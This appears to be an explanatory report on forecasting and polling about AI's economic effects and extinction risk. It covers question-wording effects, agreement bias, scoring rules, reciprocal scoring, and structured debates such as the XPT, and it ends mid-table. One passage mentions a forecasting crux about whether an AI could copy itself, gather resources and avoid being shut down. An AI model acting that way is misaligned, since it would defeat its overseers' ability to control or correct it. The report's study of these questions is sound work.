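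Karger and colleagues used the law of total variance to split the disagreement into variation within and between scenarios. They illustrate the method with two invented forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Their overall forecasts are 4.4% and 2.8%, and they differ mostly because the two disagree about how likely rapid progress is. The table compares this pair with real respondents. Its labour force figures are for the share of adults who have or want a job.

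| Share of total variance | Invented pair | Economists, growth by 2030 | Economists, labour force in 2050 | AI experts, labour force in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about outcomes within a scenario | 8% | 78.7% | 56.7% | 34.0% |
| Uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Disagreement about outcomes within a scenario | 3% | 16.1% | 39.7% | 61.7% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

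For growth, economists' disagreement about the effects of AI accounts for roughly fifty times as much of the variance as their disagreement about its pace. Disagreement about effects also accounts for more of the variance in unemployment, household income and inequality. For most outcomes, uncertainty is larger than either kind of disagreement, and its share is much bigger here than in LEAP, probably because growth forecasters all start from the same decades of official statistics, while nobody has a long record of AI's share of working hours.

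Economists disagree about the pace of AI. A quarter of them gave slow progress a probability of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. This disagreement contributes little to the differences in their growth forecasts because its contribution equals the variance of their probabilities multiplied by the square of the gap in expected growth between the scenarios. Economists expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, so a big difference in probability makes a small difference to their forecasts. If they expected it to add ten points, the 0.3 in the table would become about 30, far more than the 16.1 for disagreement about effects. The finding therefore depends on most economists expecting even very capable AI to change growth only modestly.

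The calculation also combines slow and moderate progress into one scenario, because respondents gave ranges only for their overall view and for rapid progress. An economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress disagree about pace, but the method counts part of that disagreement as being about effects. The error looks small. Economists' probabilities for slow progress typically differ from the average by about 30 points, and growth differs by 0.6 points between the two scenarios, so disagreement about pace changes forecasts by about 0.2 points. The square of that is less than 2% of the total variance.

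Karger and colleagues raise the possibility that two people who assume "rapid progress" imagine different machines. If one thinks of brilliant software and the other also thinks of capable robots, their disagreement is partly about AI itself. The written explanations suggest that this problem was limited, since most people who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

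The researchers also left out between 11% and 21% of the economists, depending on the question, because their overall range was too narrow to fit their own forecast for rapid progress. For example, someone who is almost sure that growth will be between 2% and 3% can't also give a 20% chance to a scenario in which they expect 6%. The researchers also limited growth forecasts to 10%, which some of the AI experts had exceeded. Both steps may hide some disagreement, and the limit mainly affects people who expect AI to transform the economy.

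Economists who expected modest growth most often said this was because new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. Evidence of how quickly firms reorganise their work around AI could change that view and bring the economists' forecasts closer together, but higher scores on tests of AI ability would do little.

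## Why do polls of the public give such different pictures?

Most polls of the public report the share of people who chose each answer, so the results depend heavily on which answers the pollster offered. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The same month Rethink Priorities, a think tank, asked Americans to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list, and only 4% picked AI.

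| Question | Where and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | US, April 2023 | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| How likely is AI to end the human race? | US, April 2023 | 44% very or somewhat likely |
| How likely is AI to cause extinction within 50 years? | US, April 2023 | 22% at least moderately likely |
| How likely is AI to cause extinction within 10 years? | US, April 2023 | 9% at least moderately likely |
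| Which one of these is likeliest to cause extinction? | US, April 2023 | 4% picked AI |
| What is the percentage chance that AI causes extinction by 2100? | US, June 2023 | Most common answer about 1%, median about 15% |
| Do you agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority? | US, June 2023 | 59% agreed |
| Which of these are likeliest to cause extinction? Pick up to three. | Britain, 2023 | 17% picked AI |
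| Name three likely causes of extinction in your own words. | Britain, 2024 | 9% named AI |

A campaigner who wants to show that people fear AI can quote 59%, and an opponent can quote 4%.

### What each kind of question measures

Only the percentage question measures how likely people think extinction is on a scale that means the same to everyone. It works poorly for small chances, as the XPT's "1 in X" form showed, and its results are easy to summarise in conflicting ways. In the Rethink Priorities poll, the most common answer was about 1%, but half of the sample wrote 15% or more. That median is several times the 2% that college graduates gave in the XPT's survey. The Rethink Priorities poll also asked about a warning that ranks AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which may have raised people's estimates if they read it first.

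YouGov's answer options were phrases such as "somewhat likely", and its question set no time limit, so respondents could count events at any time in the future. In the same poll, 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to end humanity, 67% thought so of world war and 62% of an act of God. Yet only 51% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within the next thousand years. Time limits probably explain much of the drop from YouGov's 44% to Rethink Priorities' 9% for the next 10 years and 22% for the next 50, though Rethink Priorities also used different phrases.

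Concern is harder to interpret because it mixes likelihood with severity, as ESPAI's ratings did. Rethink Priorities points out that "very concerned" can also describe anxiety. To measure anxiety separately, it asked how much people worried in their daily lives about any negative effects of AI. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all. This suggests that many of the nearly half of Americans who are concerned about extinction don't worry about it much day to day.

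Choosing from a list shows how people rank threats, but not how likely they think each one is. Someone who gives nuclear war a 10% chance of ending humanity will pick it over AI whether they give AI a 9% chance or none. AI's share of the answers can also rise because fewer people have another threat in mind. Rethink Priorities suspects something like this in its British survey, where supporters of the right-wing party Reform were the most likely to name AI. They were also much less likely than others to name climate change, which may have led more of them to choose AI instead.

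That survey asked 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024 to write down three likely causes of extinction. An open question like this avoids suggesting answers, but it misses threats that people would take seriously if someone mentioned them. In this survey, 58% named climate change, compared with the 38% who had picked it from YouGov's list a year earlier. Some increase is natural, because most people wrote three answers, while YouGov's respondents had picked about two on average. If the extra answers had been spread across the threats in proportion to YouGov's results, AI's share would have risen from 17% to about 25%, but it fell to 9%.

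Rethink Priorities offers two speculative explanations. People may find the danger plausible only when a pollster raises it, or they may think of it themselves but not mention it for fear of looking silly. The organization had tried to check for embarrassment in its American poll by asking respondents to guess what share of the population thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, while 9% of respondents said they held that view themselves. The gap is consistent with a little self-censorship, but people may also overestimate how worried others are.

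Agreement with a statement measures willingness to endorse everything in it at once. The warning about AI presupposes that a risk of extinction exists, ranks it with other disasters and calls for action. A person who puts the risk at one in ten thousand could still agree. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. When Rethink Priorities asked people why they rejected the statement, only about 23% disputed that AI would cause extinction. Others thought different problems were more urgent, or that the threat was too far away.

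### Worse outcomes and closer ones

Grace and colleagues compare polls on AI and jobs in which 75% of people expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, 50% were concerned about AI replacing jobs, and 68% were concerned about mass unemployment. AI can't cause mass unemployment without replacing a great many jobs, so mass unemployment must be the less likely of the two. More people were concerned about it anyway, which makes sense if concern depends on how bad an outcome is as well as how likely it is. But the polls differed in more than their wording, so it is unclear how much of the 18-point difference comes from the word "mass".

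Answers also depend on whether a question is about the country or the respondent's own life. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults in the spring whether AI would increase or decrease the number of jobs in the country, and 64% said decrease. Among those with a job, 41% expected fewer jobs in their own industry, and 36% were concerned about losing their own job or having their hours or pay cut. In the same poll, 46% thought AI's effects on society would be negative, but only 28% thought so about their own lives. These answers are consistent, since a shrinking labour market will spare most individuals. But a headline could use any of the three job figures, and each gives a different idea of how threatened workers feel.

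The way a question describes AI may affect people's answers as much as the outcome it asks about. Rethink Priorities found that 48% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm and 31% expected more harm than good. A few months earlier, Monmouth University had found 9% and 41%. Monmouth's question described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may make people think of hostile robots. The polls also offered different answer options, and 46% chose equal amounts of good and harm in Monmouth's poll, compared with 19% in Rethink Priorities'. Nobody has separated the effect of the description from that of the answer options.

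Pollsters can test how much wording matters by randomly assigning people to different versions of a question. YouGov did this in April 2023 when it asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Among people who saw only the proposal, 57% supported it. Support was 61% among those who first read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 60% among those who also read the critics' argument that a pause could sacrifice enormous benefits. YouGov concluded that wording made little difference, but only about 330 people saw each version, and with groups that small a true difference of eight or ten points could easily have shown up as four.

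### The pull of "agree"

*Agreement bias*, or acquiescence, is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. In the 1970s the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked one random group of Americans whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime. About 60% agreed. They gave another group the opposite statement, that social conditions were more to blame than individuals, and about 57% agreed.

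A small group of people who habitually agree can produce majorities for two opposing statements. If 20% of people agree with anything and the other 80% split evenly, each statement gets 20 + 40, or 60%. Some people agree to be polite, and others because finding a reason to disagree takes effort. People have few reasons ready on a subject they have hardly thought about, so polls about AI should be especially vulnerable to this effect.

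No published experiment seems to have reversed a statement about AI in this way. The closest example is an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo (Android Central, 2025). Most Americans polled thought AI would probably destroy humanity one day, and 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. At least a tenth of the sample must have called both likely. Someone could consistently believe both if they expect people to misuse a machine that is no more intelligent than humans. But people who say "likely" to any reasonable-sounding statement would give the same pair of answers. Asking respondents to choose between the two futures would have distinguished the two groups.

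The 59% who agreed with the warning about extinction probably include some people who tend to agree with any statement. If such people made up 10% of the sample, which is only a guess, removing them would leave 90 of every 100 respondents, of whom 49 (54%) agreed and 26 (29%) disagreed. Agreement bias may therefore have enlarged the majority, but it is unlikely to have created it.

### Permission not to know

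Schuman and Presser also asked about the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978, a bill that hardly anyone had heard of. About 10% of people gave an opinion when the question mentioned that they might not have one, and about 30% did when it didn't. The extra 20% presumably guessed from the bill's name.

Eileen Yam, who leads research on science and society at the Pew Research Center, told 80,000 Hours that her team often offers "Not sure" as an answer to questions about AI because the subject isn't at the front of most people's minds. About a fifth of respondents choose it on some questions. In YouGov's spring poll, the share who were unsure ranged from 4% when people described their feelings about AI to 30% when they were asked whether the federal government should block state laws on AI.

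Two polls on the pace of AI show what may happen to undecided people when a poll doesn't offer a "not sure" option. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gave people that option in February 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll for AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago.

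| AI is developing... | Pew, February | AP-NORC, September |
|---|---|---|
| Too quickly | 63% | 64% |
| At about the right pace | 19% | 25% |
| Too slowly | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | Not reported |

If Pew's undecided respondents had split like everyone else, the share answering "too quickly" would have risen to 75%. AP-NORC's result suggests that undecided people mostly choose the other two answers when pressed. The polls were seven months apart and used different panels, so opinion may also have changed in between. But the figure people quote, the share who think AI is going too fast, was almost the same in both polls.

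### What comes first

When a list of answers is long, its order can affect which ones people choose. In 1987 Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin reported an experiment in which interviewers handed people a card with 13 desirable qualities in a child, such as honesty and good manners, and asked them to pick the three most important. Half saw the list in reverse order. People picked a quality more often when it was near the top, apparently because many stopped reading once they had found three good answers. When interviewers read a list aloud over the telephone, people often favor the last items instead, since they remember those best.

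YouGov's question, which asks people to choose up to three causes of extinction, has almost the same design. A respondent who sees nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic first may stop before reaching robots. Pollsters can shuffle the list for each respondent, which spreads the effect across all the answers but doesn't remove it.

Earlier questions can also change later answers, as the Cold War survey about communist reporters showed. The best evidence on AI comes from two polls YouGov ran in April 2023. In the first, the question about the end of the human race came after one about AI overtaking human intelligence and another that mentioned "profound risks". Critics objected that these questions had primed people to worry. YouGov then polled 1,000 other people. This time it listed AI with eight other threats, let people answer that it was impossible for AI to end humanity, and asked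 about the pause only afterwards. Ten percent said it was impossible, but 46% were concerned, the same share as in the first poll.

That is reassuring, but YouGov changed several things at once, and their effects could have cancelled out. Removing the mention of profound risks should have lowered concern, but adding earlier questions about humanity ending within 10, 100 or 1,000 years could have raised it.

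Support for a pause fell from 69% in the first poll to 61% in the second, although the question was worded identically. This difference was larger than any between the three wordings. The first poll took place soon after the open letter calling for the pause, so the news may explain the drop. The questions asked before this one could also explain it.

Another result from the second poll is harder to explain by news coverage. Before naming any threat, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race from any cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later, 66% were at least somewhat concerned that nuclear weapons would end the human race, and 66% said the same of world war. Anyone with the nuclear concern should also have reported the general one, so at least 23% of the sample gave inconsistent answers. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction error, which means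 that people will tend to report more worry when asked about one named danger than about danger in general.

### American opinion in autumn 2026

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys from 2026 that asked for an overall verdict on AI. All five chose their respondents at random, so opt-in panels such as YouGov's were excluded. In every survey, more people were negative than positive. The table shows three of the five, along with results from YouGov and from Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*. Quinnipiac's figures are from its newer poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. Gallup's negative share is from Semafor's reporting.

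| Pollster | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 52% more concerned than excited | 37% "equally" | 9% |
| Gallup | Nearly 40% more harm than good | About half | 9% |
| Ipsos | 35% | "Mixed", a majority | 10% |
| YouGov | 46% | 17% "neither" | 31% |
| Quinnipiac | 53% more harm than good | None offered | 34% |

How far critics outnumber enthusiasts depends on whether a survey offers a middle answer. The ratio is almost six to one in Pew's survey, which offers one, and about three to two in Quinnipiac's, which doesn't. Taking away the middle answer roughly quadruples the positive share and hardly changes the negative one, so many of the people who call themselves "mixed" seem to lean towards optimism. The wording of the middle answer matters too. "Equally" and "mixed" suit a person who expects great benefits and great harms, while "neither positive nor negative"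 suits someone who expects little of either, which is rare among Americans.

Trends also depend on the question. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026, although the 2021 survey described AI slightly differently. Almost all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, and the figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since. By contrast, the share of people in Gallup's polling who see more harm than good in AI rose from 31% to nearly 40% in the past year. Pew's question could have missed a similar change, because someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is now alarmed would give the same answer.

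Most Americans would like AI to slow down. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports the same preference for slowing over stopping. The gap between the parties varies from poll to poll. In AP-NORC's September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI is developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. The gap was only 5 points in YouGov's (2026) late May poll. The parties may have moved apart over the summer. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI will end humanity has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

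In Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study in which rich countries with many daily users of AI tended to fear it more. Familiarity doesn't seem to calm Americans either. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of frequent users were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. But agreement bias complicates comparisons between countries. Ipsos has measured nervousness by asking people whether they agree that AI products make them nervous, and people in some countries agree with statements more readily than people in others. Those countries will look both more excited and more nervous than they are. This bias probably doesn't explain the regional pattern,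 because the excited regions were not also the nervous ones.

### Wide concern about a small chance

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser reasonably takes this to mean that 73% believe there is a risk, but the question sets a very low bar. "Could" and "potentially" both allow for a remote possibility, and something can threaten human survival without ending it. YouGov asked about a more extreme outcome, AI causing the end of the human race, and even among liberals 61% were concerned, well below Quinnipiac's figure for all Americans. Quinnipiac's 73% also includes people worried about how others will use AI. When the pollster asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

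Most people can be concerned about an outcome even if few think it likely. Suppose ten people put the chance of extinction from AI at 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 15%, 30% and 50%, and any chance of 1% or more is enough to make them somewhat concerned. Eight of the ten are concerned, but the most common answer is 1%, the median is 2%, and only one person thinks extinction is as likely as not. A threshold of 1% is reasonable. The risk of dying in a car accident is about the same size, and many people care about road safety though few expect to die that way.

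Quinnipiac and Rethink Priorities polled different people three years apart, so their results can't show how many people are concerned but give a low estimate of the risk. If both results held for the same population, half of it would put the risk below about 15% and 73% would be concerned, so at least 23% would be in both groups.

People can also think an event is likely without being very concerned about it. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 62% of Americans thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42% were concerned that one would. Some believers presumably welcome the prospect or see no point in worrying about it.

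People can think AI is likely to cause human extinction and still care more about other issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June. In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity go extinct, and 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all the voters called extinction likely but didn't name AI, so more than nine in ten of those who called it likely ranked at least two other issues above AI. Perhaps they expect extinction in the distant future, or think politicians can do nothing about it. Or perhaps "likely" was an easy answer and they don't much believe it. A pollster could find out by asking the same people when they expect extinction, how probable they think it is, and why they ranked other issues higher.

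## Do debate and rewards for accuracy change people's answers?

People who answer an opinion poll spend a few seconds on each question and lose nothing by answering carelessly. Researchers who want more considered forecasts have tried paying people for accuracy and making them defend their answers to others who disagree. Both are hard to do when the question is about the year 2100.

### Paying for an honest probability

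A *scoring rule* gives a forecast points based on the outcome, and researchers can pay people according to those points. A rule is *proper* if people can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. The most common is the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives rain a 30% chance scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if it rains and 0.3² = 0.09 if it stays dry. If they believe the chance is 30%, their expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Saying 50% would raise it to 0.25, and saying 0% would raise it to 0.30.

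Squaring the difference between the answer and the outcome gives people a reason to answer honestly. If the penalty were just the difference, someone who thought an event had a 30% chance would expect a penalty of 0.42 for answering 30% and only 0.30 for answering 0%, so people would do best to write 0% for anything they thought less likely than not. The *logarithmic rule* is also proper. Its penalty is −ln(q), where q is the probability the person gave to what actually happened, and it is much harsher on people who give a very low probability to something that then happens.

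Both rules can be applied only once the outcome is known, which may take decades. A $100 prize payable in 2100 was worth about $2 in 2022 to anyone who could earn 5% a year on their savings. A prize for forecasting extinction can be paid only if extinction doesn't happen, in which case 0% is the best answer, so a forecaster who wants the prize has an incentive to answer 0% whatever they believe.

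Rewarding accuracy is difficult for small probabilities, even when the outcome will be known soon. The table shows how much higher the average penalty is for each answer than for the correct one when the true chance of a disaster is 0.1%.

| Answer | Extra Brier score | Extra logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (correct) | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.00008 | 0.007 |
| 5% | 0.0024 | 0.046 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 0.006 |

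If each point cost $100, a person who wrote 1% would lose less than a cent on average under the Brier score and about 67 cents under the logarithmic rule. Few people would spend an evening working out which answer is right to avoid either loss. The logarithmic rule separates the answers better, but it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who writes 0% for an event that happens, and some of the XPT's superforecasters wrote zero for extinction.

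### Forecasting the forecasters

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback is slow and nobody has good short-term substitutes for the long-run outcome. They propose also rewarding people for predicting one another's judgments. These predictions are called metapredictions, and LEAP's question about which scenario its panel will choose is an example.

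The version they favour is *reciprocal scoring*. An organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, splits them into two groups that cannot communicate, and asks everyone to predict the median of the other group's forecasts. Closer predictions earn more. If one group's median for some risk is 0.4%, someone in the other group who predicted 1% is off by 0.6 percentage points. The organiser can calculate this the same day, even if the risk concerns the year 2100.

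The method relies on each person believing that the other group is capable, has seen the same evidence and is trying hard. Their best guess about the other group's answer is then the same as their own best guess about the truth. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe how this can go wrong. In their example, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Whichever answer they settle on, nobody gains by changing alone. But if everybody knows that one of them always does the careful modelling, the others have to do it too to win.

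That solution also assumes that everyone who works hard will expect the others to arrive at the same answer. This is a reasonable assumption for next month's oil price but a poor one for the risk of extinction from AI, where people who have studied the question for years disagree by factors of a hundred. To win, a forecaster on that question has to work out who is in the other group, which is a different task from estimating the risk.

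One objection is that the method rewards people for guessing the consensus. A forecaster who thinks the others are too optimistic would score better by copying their optimism, and one who has read an important article in a language that few of the others know would score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams make such private knowledge rare. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But one person who finds it will not move the team's median without convincing most of the other 49.

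### Does it work on questions with answers?

In June 2021 the researchers asked 1,284 people on Prolific to forecast quantities such as vaccinations, temperatures and oil prices for the end of that month, and randomly assigned them to three groups. In one, the five people with the best Brier scores won $100 each. In another, the prizes went to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, five people won by lottery. The table gives median errors in standard deviations, relative to the control group's mean, so more negative numbers are better.

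| Group | Error of the central forecast | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The two paid groups' central forecasts were equally accurate, and both groups were more accurate than the lottery group. When the researchers also counted the low and high values people gave, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (p = 0.03). Rewards for accuracy therefore improved people's answers, but not by much. People in the paid groups spent about 41 and 44 minutes on the survey, compared with 37 in the lottery group, while the superforecasters typically took more than two hours.

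The experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring works when people can look up recent data and extend a trend, which they can't do for extinction. When such data exist, a panel of superforecasters will be close to the truth, so predicting the panel's answer is effectively the same as predicting the outcome.

The team's second study asked harder questions. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters each estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under various policies, and reciprocal scoring determined their bonuses. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, which Karger and colleagues take as a sign that the method gives stable results. But the forecasts were too low. The forecasters' median for deaths in 2020 with no change of policy was 280,000, and the true figure was just under 379,000. They expected about 110,000 deaths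 in 2021, and there had been almost 317,000 by late September of that year. Teams that read the same epidemiological models can agree on inaccurate forecasts.

Afterwards, 19 of the forecasters answered an anonymous survey about whether they had reported what they believed. Twelve said they always had, and seven said they sometimes reported something else. Those seven put the difference at about 15% on average, which is small for a forecast of COVID deaths. The difference might be larger on a question where forecasters think the other group is badly mistaken.

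### Four months of argument

The XPT combined payment with debate. Its recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on how engaged and accurate people were. The 169 participants worked through four stages between June and October 2022. They forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then argued in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. Each team summarised the main reasons for high and low forecasts, and the organisers gave prizes for good summaries.

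For forecasts about years after 2030, the organisers used a form of reciprocal scoring. People gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the predictions about the two groups. This removed the temptation to shade their own forecasts towards the consensus, but the reciprocal score gave them no direct reward for making those forecasts carefully.

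Avital Morris, writing with the institute, says the organisers had expected discussion to bring forecasts together. Participants wrote more than five million words, but on the questions that had divided them most, such as extinction caused by AI, they disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active, although participants could earn money by persuading others.

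Some participants blamed the format when the institute announced the results. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on an early forecast about pandemics, then often waiting more than a week for comments, by which time the reasoning was no longer fresh. This person also never felt connected to their team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn, and a third had wanted to set up calls. These are only three people's impressions, but they describe a slower and less substantial debate than the total of five million words suggests.

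In their 2025 journal article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues attribute the stalemate to the tendency, mentioned earlier, to look for evidence on one's own side when correction is far off. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, when events would soon expose a mistake. Those participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

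The pattern has another possible cause. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it far exceeds human ability should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100, whether or not they fear embarrassment. This doesn't explain the overestimates of other people's views as well, but those may arise because people of every opinion tend to assume that others think as they do.

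Failure to agree does not prove that anyone was unreasonable. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people must end up with the same probability if they start from identical beliefs, know each other's current probabilities, and know each other to be rational. Philosophers doubt the assumption of identical starting beliefs most, and it looks especially doubtful here. An AI safety researcher and someone who has spent ten years forecasting elections begin with different ideas about how often the world changes abruptly.

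### Were the better guessers right?

In both groups, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The table shows the median forecasts for AI by 2100, with the number of people in the top fifth.

| | Everyone: catastrophe | Top fifth: catastrophe | Everyone: extinction | Top fifth: extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (top fifth: 16) | 2.13% | 1.82% | 0.38% | 0.088% |
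| AI experts (top fifth: 5) | 12% | 3% | 3% | 0.24% |

These lower numbers deserve extra weight if people who are better at predicting other forecasters' answers are also better at forecasting. The institute says there is evidence of such a link for short-range questions but too little evidence to say for long-range ones. It also found that superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters, and were no better than the experts at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so they may just know each other's views.

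People who assume that others agree with them will also score well if their own opinion is typical. An expert who put the risk at 0.24% was already close to the superforecasters' median and would have found it easy to guess. This can't fully explain the link between scoring well and giving low estimates, because the top superforecasters were well below their own group's median. But the experts' top fifth had only five people, too few to support much of a conclusion. The link also disappears when people are scored on predicting events instead of other people's answers, since the Forecasting Research Institute found that short-run accuracy in the XPT was unrelated to beliefs about existential risk.

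### Eight weeks with the other side

After the XPT, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never been properly exposed to the arguments about AI, and that a couple of months discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller and far more intensive project, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%. They also recruited 11 people, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

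The sceptics read a set of essays on why AI might be dangerous and questioned AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. They had to summarise each other's views before looking for a *crux*, a question whose answer would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

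| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics did not move in any clear direction. Five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another raised theirs only to correct a typing error. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of those six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Only one of the six cited an argument about the danger itself, which was about how often other species had died out after humans arrived. There was no comparison group that forecast twice without debating, so we can't tell how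 much of the five-point fall came from the debate and how much from the news that spring.

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against Alexander's explanation, since each camp could summarise the other's arguments well. Differing expectations about the next few years also explained little of the disagreement. The question whose answer they expected to narrow it most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the concerned camp would become less worried if it did not. Even so, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

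The two camps' long-run forecasts were closer. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that at least one of several terrible outcomes, including extinction and a collapse in human wellbeing, would happen in the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

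The Forecasting Research Institute attributes much of this to general outlook. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species appeared. A few dozen hours of discussing AI are unlikely to change either outlook. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their views, which suggests that people were partly relying on the judgment of those they trust.

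Beliefs shift somewhat more often when scientists work with their rivals. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could run studies together and look at the results, while the AI forecasters would have to wait until 2030 for theirs.

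A persistent gap in probabilities matters less for some decisions than for others, because people can argue for months about whether a risk is 1% or 25% and still want the same response. In surveys of the XPT's participants, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the threats to humanity. One sceptic in the follow-up said that a 1% risk was a high risk.

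### An hour at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke to an audience for 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for 35, raising counterarguments he had gathered beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares report that the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it.

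The 20-point jump comes largely from the answer form. The researchers counted everyone in the 40% to 60% band as answering 50% and everyone in the next band up as answering 70%, so a few people crossing the 60% line can move the median by 20 points. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Measured in odds, the Harvard mean rose by a factor of about 1.3 after an hour's talk, and the concerned group's mean fell by about the same factor over eight weeks of argument in the follow-up debate. The clearest difference is that the Harvard audience moved in the direction the speaker wanted.

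Familiarity with the arguments made people harder to move.

| How much people already knew | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
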